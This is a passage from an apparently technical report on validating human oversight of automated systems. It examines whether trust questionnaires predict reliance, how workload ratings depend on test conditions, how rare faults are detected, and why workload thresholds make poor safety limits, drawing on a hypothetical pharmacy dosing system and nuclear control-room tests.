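Many researchers change the scale, usually to fit the system they are studying. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the trust questionnaires they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the TIAS, warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine it. Even a change of name can matter, because the name of a technology affects how people judge it. An applicant that cites a published validation should therefore check that its operators saw the same wording.

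Researchers can reach different conclusions about the scale from the same data. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the experiment with videos, concluded that the TIAS was only "somewhat acceptable", and only after some statements were removed. It found better results for the Trust Scale for the AI Context, an eight-item questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues. The 2025 version keeps all 12 TIAS statements and accepts the scale as long as researchers score trust and distrust separately.

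### The short form and the intention to rely

Answering 12 questions interrupts work, so researchers usually give the TIAS only at the end of a task. McGrath and colleagues wanted a version that people could complete repeatedly. They first tested the full scale on two groups of 270 people, who read descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car or a medical app. Trust scores were much higher for systems described as performing well or acting fairly than for those described as performing poorly or acting unfairly.

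The researchers used these answers to choose statements 6, 10 and 11 for the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS), which covers only confidence, reliability and trust itself. When they tested the short form on new participants, it distinguished good systems from bad ones about as well as the full scale did.

The scale's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was .97, and Razin and Feigh advise that a value above .95 suggests redundant questions. The three statements may therefore be versions of the same question. The scale is still acceptable for tracking a person's overall impression during a shift, but it cannot be used to find out why the impression changed.

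Scores on the full scale also strongly predicted people's stated intention to use a system. Together with age, gender, general attitudes and system quality, trust scores explained over 70% of the variance in intention, and trust was the only significant predictor when all of these were in the model. But nobody in these studies used a system. Participants rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" just after rating how far they could trust it, so a strong relationship is unsurprising. McGrath and colleagues also chose the three short-form statements partly because they correlated with intention. They acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions and recommend testing the scales against behaviour.

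The videos have the same limitation. Viewers could see that a chatbot was talking nonsense, but they never had to decide whether to accept its answers. The study therefore shows that trust scores respond to obvious failures, but it did not measure reliance or the intention to rely. A plausible but wrong dose is a much harder test for a trust scale, because a pharmacist who does not notice the error has no reason to trust the system less.

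### Why more trust is not safer

Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that researchers and developers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. Overtrust can lead people to rely on automation when it is wrong (misuse), and undertrust can lead them to reject it when it is right (disuse). A company may be tempted to present high trust as an achievement, because a reliable system is of little use if people reject what it proposes, but high trust may be overtrust.

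Experience does not always calibrate trust well. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, on ten drives over two months. Their TIAS scores rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The drivers had read about the system's limitations in the owner's manual, but they forgot the ones they did not encounter on the road. A company that measured only trust would have seen a favourable trend while the drivers were forgetting when they might have to take over.

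The TIAS also cannot show whether trust matches reliability, because no calculation converts a system's accuracy, such as 95%, into a rating between 1 and 7. If the drug company reports only the 5.8, an assessor cannot tell whether that level of trust is too high, too low or about right, so the score alone cannot support a safety claim.

Reliance is easier to compare with what the system did. It requires two rates:

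over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose two groups of pharmacists each review 1,000 proposed changes, of which 50 are wrong. Both groups have a mean trust score of 5.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 80% |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 950 | 95 | 19 |
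| Under-reliance | 10% | 2% |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 895 | 941 |

Group B approves four times as many dangerous changes as Group A, although the two groups have the same trust score and Group B makes more correct decisions overall. Of the changes Group B approves, 4.1% are wrong, compared with 1.2% for Group A. Group B's rate is hardly better than the 5% that would reach patients without a pharmacist.

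Neither group matches the 950 correct decisions that would result from accepting everything. This is common in experiments. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that people often bring the accuracy of the combined team down to the automation's own level or below it, because they reject some of its correct advice. Whether the loss matters depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong change does w times as much harm as rejecting a right one, Group A is safer when

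10w + 95 < 40w + 19

which means when w is greater than about 2.5. In a hospital, an overdose is probably far more than 2.5 times as bad as a delay while someone reconsiders a correct dose. The balance could be different for a system that proposes urgent treatment.

A company has to report both rates, because a pharmacist who rejected every output would have an over-reliance rate of zero. The company also needs enough wrong outputs to calculate the over-reliance rate, and it usually has to insert them deliberately.

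A group that relies on a system exactly as often as the system is right may still offer little protection, because protection depends on rejecting the outputs that are wrong. Patton describes "probability matching", in which people agree with automation at a rate equal to its reliability. If pharmacists approved 95% of changes without being able to tell right from wrong, they would accept about 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong ones. Their reliance would look perfectly calibrated on average, but their over-reliance rate would be 95%.

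An alarm system's silence is also an output, so operators can accept either a false alarm or a silence when something is wrong. Patton calls agreement with an alarm "compliance" and agreement with silence "reliance", and separates the two because different faults affect them. Frequent false alarms make people respond more slowly or ignore alarms, while frequent misses make them check more often when the system is quiet. If the drug company changed its system to flag only doubtful orders, the important over-reliance rate would be the share of dangerous orders that pharmacists let through because no flag appeared.

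### How well trust ratings predict reliance

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both attitudes and behaviour and found that the average correlation between the two across people was "quite low". This suggests that a high trust score is a poor warning that someone will accept wrong outputs.

In an earlier version of the review, Patton lists 25 correlations between trust ratings and what people did, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with its advice. The average correlation was .15, which explains about 2% of the variance. Under the same assumptions as for the SA scores, a person with above-median trust has about a 55% chance of above-median reliance. The average is lower than the .26 between SA and performance.

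The 25 individual correlations range from −.23 to .71. Eight are negative, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to rely on it slightly less. The .71 came from an experiment with six people, and another correlation from the same 1996 paper, also based on six people, was −.16. The average may be slightly too high, because one paper reported a significant correlation with reliance but gave no figure for a non-significant one with compliance.

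Imprecise ratings are unlikely to explain such a weak relationship. In the validation studies, the full TIAS had an alpha of about .94. Even if the reliance measure had a reliability of only .5, correcting for imprecise measurement would raise the correlation from .15 to .15 / √(.94 × .5) = .22. However, alpha shows only that people answered consistently within one sitting. If their trust changed during the task, a single rating at the end would miss the change, and the true relationship could be stronger than .22.

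Most of these studies counted any agreement with the automation as reliance, whether the automation was right or wrong. This is a more serious problem for a safety case, because a trust score could predict how often people agree with a system without predicting how many dangerous outputs they accept. In the worked example, Group A accepted 865 changes and Group B accepted 971, and most of the difference came from correct changes.

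*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared TIAS scores with directly recorded behaviour. Seventeen US Army aviators completed four five-minute trials on a simulation with the same four kinds of task as in Vogl and colleagues' study. They could hand any task to an automated assistant, either on their own initiative or when prompted, and they filled in the TIAS after each trial. Their scores did not predict how long they used the automation, how often they handed over a task unprompted, or how often they followed a prompt.

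Task type and workload mattered much more. Aviators handed fuel management to the automation at least once in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but radio communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. Whether the automation was right 70% or 90% of the time had no clear effect on how much they used it, though five minutes may be too short to notice the difference.

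Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest relationship. In a simple comparison of 17 people, a correlation must reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so such a test would usually miss a true correlation of .15. The study does make it unlikely that trust was the main influence on these aviators' behaviour. Ranes and colleagues conclude that self-reported trust is not enough to predict how aviators will use automation.

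Razin and Feigh's meta-analysis combined results from experiments with multi-part questionnaires to estimate how beliefs about a system, such as whether it is competent, relate to each other and to trust. They did not study how those beliefs lead to a decision to accept or reject something. Their findings can support the claim that a questionnaire measures trust, but not the link between trust and what pharmacists do, which the drug company also has to show.

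One defence of trust scales is that correlations across people understate their value, because trust may vary too little among people using the same system to predict much. Comparisons between systems look more favourable, since Patton found that trust and reliance consistently rose together when researchers made automation more reliable. But higher reliability can raise both without making trust a good substitute for reliance. Patton and Wickens found that it raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A company that used trust ratings to estimate how much more its pharmacists would rely on an improved system would probably overestimate the change.

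### Explaining misuse and disuse

A weak predictor can still help to explain behaviour that a company has already measured. Suppose Group B accepts 80% of wrong changes. Some of those pharmacists may believe that the system rarely makes mistakes, while others may doubt it but have too many orders to check. Separate trust and distrust scores would help the company to tell them apart. It could then show examples of the system's errors to the pharmacists who trust it too much, and give the overloaded ones more time or fewer orders.

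Trust may also affect how closely people watch a system. Patton reports an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, measured by where people looked, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. This correlation is twice as strong as the one between trust and reliance, and it gives some support to Vogl and colleagues, who interpreted longer looks as lower trust in their eye-tracking study. But the average combines only three correlations, from two studies with 41 people in total. If the relationship holds for overseers, rising trust could be an early sign of less careful checking, before anyone accepts a serious error.

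Trust scores can explain more about reliance on automation when researchers also measure people's confidence in their own ability. In Patton's own experiments, participants managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and could choose whether to use automation. They used it more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. An experienced pharmacist might therefore trust the system a great deal but still reject many of its correct proposals because she trusts her own judgement more.

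Circumstances can also prevent people from acting on their trust. Patton cites a theory by Hoff and Bashir that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them. Both conditions could apply to a pharmacist whose hospital requires her to use the system and who seldom learns what happened to the patients. Low trust might then have no effect on her approvals but still make her work more stressful. Patton considers this stress a reason to measure trust even where it does not predict reliance.

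The drug company could test these explanations by recording trust, distrust, self-confidence and workload alongside the two error rates. If over-reliance rises with workload but is unrelated to trust, a campaign to make pharmacists more sceptical would probably do little to help patients, and the company should reduce the number of orders each pharmacist has to check.

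## How test conditions change the scores

The drug company would learn a lot from a trial that recorded trust, workload and both error rates, but the results would depend partly on how it ran the trial. The pharmacists might report low workload because the test orders were simple, or catch nearly every planted error because they knew errors were coming. Test conditions like these can make a system look safer than it will be in use. Other conditions make it look less safe, and for some the direction of the effect is unknown.

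### What people did before the rating

People rate a task partly by comparing it with others they have just done. Hart calls this a context effect and lists it among the known problems of the NASA-TLX, along with people's tendency to fit the scale to the range of tasks in the experiment. A pharmacist who has just finished a difficult batch of orders may give the next batch a low workload rating, which would make the system seem less demanding than it is.

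Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the difficulty of one task changes the workload ratings given to the next. Fischer (1995), in *The Effect of Previous Levels of Workload in a Simulated Flight Task*, describes a 1992 study in which Hancock and colleagues had twelve people keep a small animated plane inside a circle on a screen. Each session began and ended with a task of medium difficulty. Ratings rose from the first medium task to the second when the task in between was easy, and fell when it was hard. Fischer used the same design for a simulated flight, with crosswinds of 2, 12 or 22 knots in the middle trial, and found no such effect in another twelve people. Voorheis, Moroney and colleagues (2005), in *In Search of Workload Context Effects Using a Compensatory Tracking Task*, list two more flight-simulation studies that found none. A modest effect could easily go undetected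 in samples as small as twelve, so the question is still open.

*Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking* reports an experiment in which people did several tasks at once for four minutes at an easy level, four at a hard level and four at the easy level again. Their average NASA-TLX scores were 56.9, 76.5 and 51.6. The easy level may have seemed easier the second time by contrast with the hard one, or because people had practised for eight minutes by then. The five-point drop between the two easy periods is also small compared with the typical spread between individuals, which was 12 or 13 points.

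Task order can also affect the rating when people give one rating for a whole session. Peterson and Kozhokar (2017), in *Peak-End Effects for Subjective Mental Workload Ratings*, gave people the same three tasks in different orders. When the hardest task came last, people rated the session significantly higher on mental demand and effort. The overall score was also higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. A trial that ends with a quiet half-hour may therefore get lower workload ratings than one that ends in a crisis, even if the work is otherwise the same.

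Hart's remedy is to give people explicit experiences or instructions as reference points. *The Effect of Delayed Report on Subjective Ratings of Mental Workload* (Eggemeier, Crabtree and LaPointe, 1983) provides some indirect support. Forty-eight students watched letters appear on a screen and kept count of how often each of four letters occurred. Each student did the task at only one of three speeds, but all had first practised on the same range of easier and harder versions. Their workload ratings distinguished the slowest speed from the two faster ones, although counting errors did not differ significantly. In the typing experiment by Babaei and colleagues, where each person also saw only one version, the ratings did not distinguish easy from hard.

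The shared practice may not explain the difference in results, because the two experiments used different questionnaires and tasks, and Eggemeier and colleagues had no group without the practice. It would still take the drug company little effort to have every pharmacist rate one easy and one hard batch of orders before the trial begins.

### Delay and the form itself

Eggemeier and colleagues mainly studied how a delay between doing a task and rating it affects the ratings. They used the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), in which people rate time pressure, mental effort and stress on three-point scales. Each of 48 students rated one run of the task immediately and another after 15 minutes of playing a video game. The average rating did not change significantly, but 31 students gave different ratings after the delay, 20 higher and 11 lower.

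If delay had no systematic effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Some students would also have changed their ratings without any delay, since they were rating two separate runs. *The Effect of Intervening Task Performance on Subjective Workload Ratings*, a study of 30 people, found that filling the delay with more memory tasks did not significantly change the average rating either. A short delay therefore seems tolerable for a group average but riskier for an individual's score, and it does not clearly bias ratings up or down.

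A rating at the end of an eight-hour shift is harder to defend, because the pharmacist has to sum up hours of uneven work in one number. *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload* (Verwey and Veltman, 1996) tested twelve drivers in a real car and found that ratings could detect periods of high load lasting only ten seconds. A company worried about a brief rush of orders can ask the pharmacist to rate the rush instead of the whole shift.

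Scores may depend on whether people answer on paper or on a screen, and on layout and rounding. *A self-analysis of the NASA-TLX workload measure* (Noyes and Bruneau, 2007) found higher workload scores on a computer than on paper, but *Evaluation of Electronic Formats of the NASA Task Load Index* found no significant difference between the paper form and an electronic replica. If an applicant collects scores for a new design on a tablet and compares them with old paper scores, the new design might look worse than it is. Using the same form for both designs avoids this problem.

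Misreading the performance scale, on which low numbers are good, is a more serious problem. *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026) confirmed that the reversal confuses people, and in *Beyond performance*, a study of trainee pilots, nearly half the participants read the scale backwards. Suppose a pharmacist thinks she did well and should mark 30, but marks 70 instead. Her raw score rises by 40 / 6 = 6.7 points. If she thinks she did badly and should mark 80, but marks 20, her score falls by 10 points. The mistake makes a good design look more demanding and a bad one look less demanding. Understating the demands of a bad design is the more dangerous error for a safety case.

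### Who takes part

The NRC expects an applicant to test its control room with people like those who will work in it, meaning licensed operators rather than engineers or trainers. The applicant should exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they are known to be good or unusually experienced. These people would probably perform better than an ordinary crew, so including them would make the design look better than it is.

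Training can bias the results in either direction. People who are still learning a system tend to find it harder than they will after a month, so testing them too early makes the design look worse. Rehearsing the test scenarios makes it look better. The NRC's solution is to train participants as the plant would train its own staff, until their performance stops improving from one trial to the next, without teaching them the scenarios they will face.

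Scores also vary with experience and occupation. Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* combined NASA-TLX scores from 87 healthcare studies. In one study of emergency physicians, average scores ranged from 48 to 54 depending on experience. Across studies of real clinical work, nurses averaged 63 and physicians 40. A company therefore cannot test a product on physicians and assume the same workload for nurses. The gap does not show that nurses would rate the same task higher, because the two professions do different work.

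Nurses averaged 65 on the performance scale and physicians 30, which adds almost six points to the gap in overall scores. Nurses may really have thought they were doing worse, but if many people misread this scale, some of those points may be an error.

A personal stake in the outcome can also bias the results in either direction. A pharmacist might rate the drug system too highly because she helped to choose it, or too low because she expects it to replace her. The NRC describes four ways participants can bias a test without meaning to deceive. They may favour the outcome they want, give the testers what they seem to want, guess how the results ought to differ between conditions, or try harder because someone is watching. Trying harder will usually make the system look better than it is.

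Testers can also introduce bias, for example by glancing at the right screen or marking a doubtful response generously. To limit this, the NRC wants standard instructions for participants, trained testers, and a validation team that took no part in the design. The team may still work for the designers' organisation, which gives it some interest in a good result.

### How hard and how long the scenarios are

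A workload score depends heavily on how much the researchers give people to do. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares 19 articles in which researchers used versions of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, software that combines monitoring, tracking, radio calls and fuel management. NASA-TLX scores averaged 25.3 for the easy versions and 62.8 for the hard ones. But the averages for individual easy versions ranged from 10 to 56, and for hard versions from 45 to 77, so some researchers' easy versions produced higher scores than other researchers' hard versions.

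The rate of events that participants had to deal with explained 74% of the variance in scores among the hard versions and 23% among the easy ones. The pharmacists' score of 38 out of 100 is therefore hard to interpret without the number of orders per hour. A test with a lower event rate than the busiest real shifts makes the system look better than it would on those shifts.

The applicant should also deliberately give each crew a balanced mix of scenarios and vary their order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because chance evens out the mix only when there are many crews.

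Short tests are weak evidence about people who monitor a system for hours. The two groups of army aviators worked in blocks of ten and five minutes, which is too short for much boredom or fatigue to set in. Some changes take longer than any ordinary trial. The drivers who used adaptive cruise control forgot the limitations they had not encountered over two months, and pharmacists who seldom work out doses themselves may get worse at it over a year. A short trial therefore usually makes a system that needs supervision look better than it is. But if the trial is so short that participants are still learning the controls, it can make the system look worse.

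### Expected faults and first failures

Participants who know that a test is about catching errors will look for errors. Even if nobody tells them, an unusual setting and a row of observers are strong hints. A warning helps them further, so a test that includes one makes any system that can fail without warning look better than it is. According to de Winter and Eisma, hundreds of driving-simulator studies have examined drivers taking over from an automated car that asks them to, usually with five to seven seconds to avoid an accident. In cars that need constant supervision, drivers often have only about a second, and in many cases they have to act before the car registers a problem. De Winter and Eisma say that researchers have hardly studied these take-overs without a warning.

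The first-failure effect is people's tendency to respond worse to the first failure of a system that has always worked than to later failures. Before the first failure, they have never seen the system go wrong and may have stopped checking for errors. Afterwards, they know that it can fail and roughly what a failure looks like.

An average detection rate can hide this effect. Suppose 20 pharmacists each face 20 planted errors, and half of the pharmacists miss their first error. If they then catch 95% of the others, they catch 371 of the 400 errors, or 93%. On a real ward, months might pass between serious errors, and the pharmacists' suspicion may fade in that time. Each error would then be more like the first one in the test, which only 50% of the pharmacists caught.

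### Why people miss rare faults more often

Rare faults would be harder to catch even for a pharmacist who never got bored. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions made from uncertain evidence, shows why. It uses a number to represent how suspicious each order looks to the pharmacist. This number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0 for correct orders and d for wrong ones. The two curves overlap, so some correct orders look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

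The pharmacist has to choose a threshold and reject every order above it. The threshold that causes the least expected harm is

threshold = d/2 + ln(β) / d

β = (share of right orders / share of wrong orders) × (harm of rejecting a right order / harm of accepting a wrong one)

As wrong orders become rarer, β rises and so does the threshold. A suspicious-looking order is then more likely to be right, so it takes stronger evidence to justify rejecting it. The table shows the results for d = 3, assuming that accepting a wrong order does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

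| Share of orders that are wrong | Wrong orders missed | Right orders rejected | Wrong orders missed per 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 71 |
| 1% | 23% | 1.2% | 23 |
| 0.1% | 51% | 0.1% | 5 |

The pharmacist is equally good at telling right orders from wrong ones in all three rows. She misses a larger share of the wrong orders as they become rarer only because she needs stronger evidence before judging an order wrong. Real people do not know the exact rate of errors and may adjust their threshold less than she does. But they may also look less carefully when they seldom find anything, which would increase the share they miss.

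If the company tested its pharmacists with 20% of orders wrong and used the 4% miss rate to predict how they would perform with 0.1% wrong, it would overstate how well they protect patients. The total number of missed errors still falls as errors become rarer, so the miss rate matters most to a claim such as "pharmacists catch 96% of wrong doses". It also matters when the company estimates risk by multiplying the system's error rate by the miss rate, as in the backup pump calculation.

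A test full of faults makes some measures look worse. The pharmacists would reject 12% of correct orders in the test and far fewer in practice, so the system would seem to cause more delays than it will. Workload ratings would probably be too high as well, because dealing with a suspicious order takes longer than approving a normal one.

Testing at a realistic error rate takes a long time. To show one pharmacist 20 wrong orders at a rate of 1%, the company would need 2,000 orders, which is about 67 hours of work at 30 an hour. It could instead give many pharmacists one or two errors each, after a long run of correct orders. It could also test separate groups at rates of 20%, 5% and 1% to see how quickly detection gets worse as errors become rarer, although any estimate for much lower rates would be an extrapolation.

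### Simulators and real work

In Hertzum's review, the average NASA-TLX score was 42 in 50 laboratory studies without real patients and 49 in 37 studies of work in real clinics. Hertzum suggests that real work may involve more multitasking and has real consequences, and concludes that scores from the two settings are not directly comparable. Taken at face value, the difference means that laboratory tests understate the workload of using a system in a real clinic by about seven points.

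However, the real-life and laboratory studies did not use matching tasks or participants. Nurses were the participants in 14 of the 37 real-life studies but only two of the 50 laboratory studies.

| Participants | Laboratory average (studies) | Real-life average (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 48 (2) | 63 (14) |
| Physicians | 42 (22) | 40 (16) |
| Others | 41 (26) | 40 (7) |
| All | 42 (50) | 49 (37) |

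Without the nurses, the averages are about 41 in the laboratory and 40 in real life, so the whole gap comes from one profession with hardly any laboratory data. The review gives good reason not to assume that scores from one setting apply to the other, but it does not establish which setting produces higher scores. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same people doing the same task in both settings.

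Performance may also be either better or worse in a simulator than in real use. Participants could be less careful because they know that nobody will get hurt, or more careful because they know that someone is watching. De Winter and Eisma argue that laboratory research has exaggerated the dangers of automated driving. They cite a study of real driving with Tesla's Autopilot in which drivers remained "functionally vigilant", and interviews in which some drivers reported being more attentive and less tired. These findings are a reason not to assume that real supervisors always do worse than test participants, although people who choose to buy such a system may differ from those whose employer requires them to use one.

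A simulator has to do more than look realistic. In *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems*, Johnson and Buczkowski (2026) reviewed 26 eye-tracking studies from simulators and rated each simulator's cognitive fidelity, which is how well it preserves the way people have to handle information in the real task. A simulator with high cognitive fidelity requires people to combine several sources of information, act at the right time and deal with uncertainty. The average correlation between where people looked and how well they performed was .48 with high fidelity, .18 with medium and .07 with low. Visual realism did not account for the differences.

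More than 80% of the studies were in the high-fidelity group, so the other two averages come from five studies at most. The correlations also concern performance in the simulator, which may differ from performance at work. Still, the idea is useful for planning a test. The drug company could copy its real screen perfectly and still remove most of the difficulty by supplying complete patient records and no telephone calls. The NRC asks for both kinds of realism. The simulator should reproduce the plant's displays, noise and lighting, as well as its behaviour, including any delays in information reaching the operators.

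The strongest reason to use simulators despite these doubts is that some events are too dangerous or too rare to study any other way. The hypothetical backup pump would fail about once in 100 years, and no regulator would let an applicant disable it in a running plant to test whether the crew notices. In a simulator, the applicant can make the pump fail for every crew under the same conditions and compare two designs.

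A simulator also lets the company check responses against known answers. A hospital's records include the wrong doses that pharmacists stopped, but a dose that nobody questioned may look like any other order, so the records can miss the errors that matter most. In a simulated shift, the company knows how many wrong doses it planted and can calculate the share that got through. It could also plant a few errors in live work, with a second pharmacist ready to intercept them, and check whether the detection rate resembles the one in the simulator.

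### What a test report should record

To judge whether a result is likely to hold in operation, a reader needs a test report that describes the conditions in enough detail to compare them with real work.

| Part of the test | What the report should record |
|---|---|
| Rating | Wording, layout and rounding; paper or screen; time between task and rating; what participants had practised and rated beforehand |
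| People | Recruitment, occupation, experience and training; part in earlier tests; ties to the developer; what the testers told them |
| Scenarios | Events per hour, length and order for each crew, compared with the busiest and longest real shifts |
| Faults | Number and share of faulty outputs; any warnings; whether participants expected faults; how long the system worked correctly before the first one; results for the first fault separately |
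| Setting | Differences from the workplace in displays, delays, interruptions, other duties and consequences |

The NRC also expects the applicant to explain how the test's limitations could affect its conclusions. One example it gives is a test with no conflict between safety and productivity. Similarly, a pharmacist in a trial can spend five minutes on a doubtful order without keeping a nurse waiting for the drug, as might happen on a ward. The NRC wants a margin of error as well, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test.

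Published studies often fall short of this standard. Babaei and colleagues reviewed papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction and found widespread problems in how researchers administered the NASA-TLX and reported the results. An applicant citing someone else's scores may therefore have to ask the researchers for the original questionnaire, instructions and scenarios to show that the test resembled its own operation.

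## Acceptance thresholds, comparisons and sample size

Even when a test resembles real work, someone has to decide what score is good enough. The pharmacists rated their workload at 38 out of 100. The drug company would like to call that acceptable, but it needs a criterion and a reason for choosing that criterion other than that the system meets it.

The NRC expects an applicant to record a "human engineering discrepancy" whenever performance misses a criterion. The applicant has to resolve the discrepancy before the design is accepted if the measure is pass/fail, but can sometimes justify leaving it uncorrected if the measure is diagnostic.

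### Four bases for a criterion

The NRC's four possible bases for a criterion are an engineering requirement, a benchmark system, a norm from earlier systems and expert judgement. All four are easier to apply to the time an operator takes to notice a failed pump than to a NASA-TLX score.

Engineers can derive a time requirement from analysis, for example by calculating how fast a tank loses water and concluding that operators have ten minutes to act. No similar calculation produces a maximum workload rating, because points on a questionnaire have no physical meaning. But an applicant can express a workload requirement as a time limit. NASA's technical brief *Cognitive Workload* (2023) recommends the NASA-TLX and the Bedford scale, on which people judge how much mental capacity they had to spare, to help determine whether the user can process all the information and carry out all the actions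 in the time required. Timing the actions is a more direct way to check whether they can be completed in time.

A benchmark is a system that reviewers already accept. If crews rate the old control room at 45, the applicant might require the new one to score no more than 55. This avoids having to decide what 45 means in itself, but the ten-point margin still needs justification. In a paper for the 2015 NEA workshop, O'Hara listed two open problems with benchmarks: when a comparison is appropriate if the plant has also changed, and how large a difference should cause concern.

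A norm draws on many earlier systems instead of one. For workload, an applicant would ideally have NASA-TLX scores from twenty control rooms with good safety records, all collected with the same form in similar scenarios. Usually it can find only research studies, which are a poor substitute.

Expert judgement is the easiest basis to obtain for a threshold. A panel of instructors could agree that a workload rating of 60 is too high for an accident scenario, but they have no special knowledge of what an operator means by 60. It would be better to show them recordings of crews at work, ask which operators seemed overloaded, and then look up the ratings those operators gave.

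### The search for a workload limit

Human factors researchers use the term "redline" for a workload score beyond which performance collapses. In theory, operators can keep performance steady by trying harder only until they have no capacity left. If researchers could find a redline, applicants could use it as their requirement.

The best-known redline is for SWAT, the questionnaire that Eggemeier and colleagues used. Researchers set it at 40, plus or minus 10, mainly from laboratory tasks, and a later simulation of air-to-ground combat gave an estimate in the same range. The pharmacists' 38 can't be compared with this redline because it comes from a different questionnaire. Even a SWAT average of 38 would be above a limit of 30 but below a limit of 50.

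Braarud and Pignoni (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators*, conclude that researchers still lack ways to identify a redline or an acceptable level of workload, although practitioners often ask for them. One difficulty is that professionals adapt to high workload. Braarud and Pignoni reviewed 21 technical reports, published between 2001 and 2020, on simulator studies with nuclear operators at Halden. In demanding scenarios, operators paid less attention to the overall state of the plant and got worse at acknowledging alarms. Some crews stayed on one procedure step for 10 to 15 minutes. Supervisors took over tasks from overloaded operators, and when a supervisor was overloaded, the reactor operator helped to lead the team.

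These adaptations protect the most important results, so a crew may still meet its time limits after it has stopped checking its work. They also make the workload limit depend on the situation, because a crew that can postpone minor tasks or hand them to a colleague can handle more work than a crew that cannot.

Matthews and colleagues stress that ratings, physiological signals and performance often disagree, so an acceptance limit on one would not correspond to a fixed point on the others. People also rate a task partly by comparing it with what they have just done, so the same task could fall on either side of a limit depending on what came before it.

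Braarud and Pignoni propose looking for changes in behaviour instead. They expect a crew's communication to become more frequent and formal as workload rises, then scattered once workload is excessive. If so, that change would show the limit for that crew in that scenario, but they found no studies that had tested this hypothesis across different levels of workload. An earlier simulator study by Braarud and others used operators' speech and interaction with the plant's systems to classify workload with 72% accuracy. However, the researchers took the operators' own ratings as the correct answers, so they could not use the method to determine whether a rating was too high.

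### Why a percentile is not a safety limit

Grier (2015) offers a different kind of reference value in *How High is High?*, a meta-analysis of overall NASA-TLX scores. A company can use the distribution of published scores to see where its own score ranks. If the pharmacists' 38 were lower than 70% (an invented figure) of published scores, the company might describe their workload as low.

That ranking would depend on which tasks researchers had chosen to study, and many researchers make tasks difficult on purpose. If they published another hundred studies of very hard tasks, the pharmacists' 38 would rank lower among published scores, even though the pharmacists' work had not changed.

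A distribution of published scores also does not show which tasks people did safely. If a regulator set the limit at the 90th percentile, a tenth of the scores would exceed it even if every task were safe, and nine-tenths would pass even if most of the tasks were dangerous.

The right comparison also depends on the job. A score of 50 in real clinical work would be low for nurses and high for physicians, based on the averages in Hertzum (2021). A very low score is not necessarily good. An assessor can use a percentile to identify an unusual score worth investigating, but not to show that the score is safe.

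### Screening for overload

A cut-off that only determines which scores to investigate can be useful without being a safety limit. In 2020, Braarud published a technique based on the NASA-TLX to screen for acceptable mental workload, and applied it to control room validation. Braarud and Pignoni later concluded that methods for assessing acceptable workload are lacking, which suggests that the technique did not settle where the limit is.

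An invented example shows how an applicant could derive a screening cut-off and why it should differ from a limit for rejecting designs. Suppose experts review recordings of 200 operators and judge that ten were overloaded. The applicant then compares two cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Overloaded operators above it | Other operators above it | Share of those above it who were overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
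| 50 | 9 of 10 | 51 of 190 | 15% |
| 70 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 190 | 38% |

A cut-off of 50 is the better choice for screening, because a false alarm leads only to an interview, while a missed case could leave a dangerous design in place. It still misses one overloaded operator in ten. A score above 50 would be a bad reason to reject a design, because most of the operators who scored that high were coping. The cut-off would also need checking again before anyone used it for a different job or a different version of the questionnaire.

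NuScale, a US company that designs small nuclear reactors, used workload scores in a similar way. It wanted to show that three licensed operators could run twelve reactors from one control room. Its *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) describes a test in which two crews each worked through three demanding scenarios in a simulator. The pass/fail criteria included whether crews completed required actions in time, while workload and situation awareness served as diagnostic measures. The analysts paid more attention to deviations in NASA-TLX scores than to their absolute level, so that they would notice small changes even when workload was low. When a score met preset criteria for follow-up, they investigated it using questions, observations and the crews' own critiques.

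This is a sensible use of the questionnaire, because no one had to defend a particular number as safe. Both crews met all the pass/fail criteria, and NuScale concluded that three operators were enough. But two crews are a small sample for judging every future crew. All six operators had also taken part in NuScale's earlier validation tests, so the work may have been easier for them than for a newly trained crew.

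### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An applicant who uses an old design as a benchmark cannot conclude that the new one is equally demanding just because an ordinary significance test shows no significant difference. The test starts from the assumption that the designs do not differ, and the applicant rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising were it true. A small study rarely produces data that surprising, even when the designs differ.

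Suppose nine crews work under both designs, and the applicant subtracts each crew's old workload score from its new one. The differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the standard error of their average is 15/√9 = 5. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the average difference must be at least 2.31 × 5 ≈ 11.5 points in either direction to be significant.

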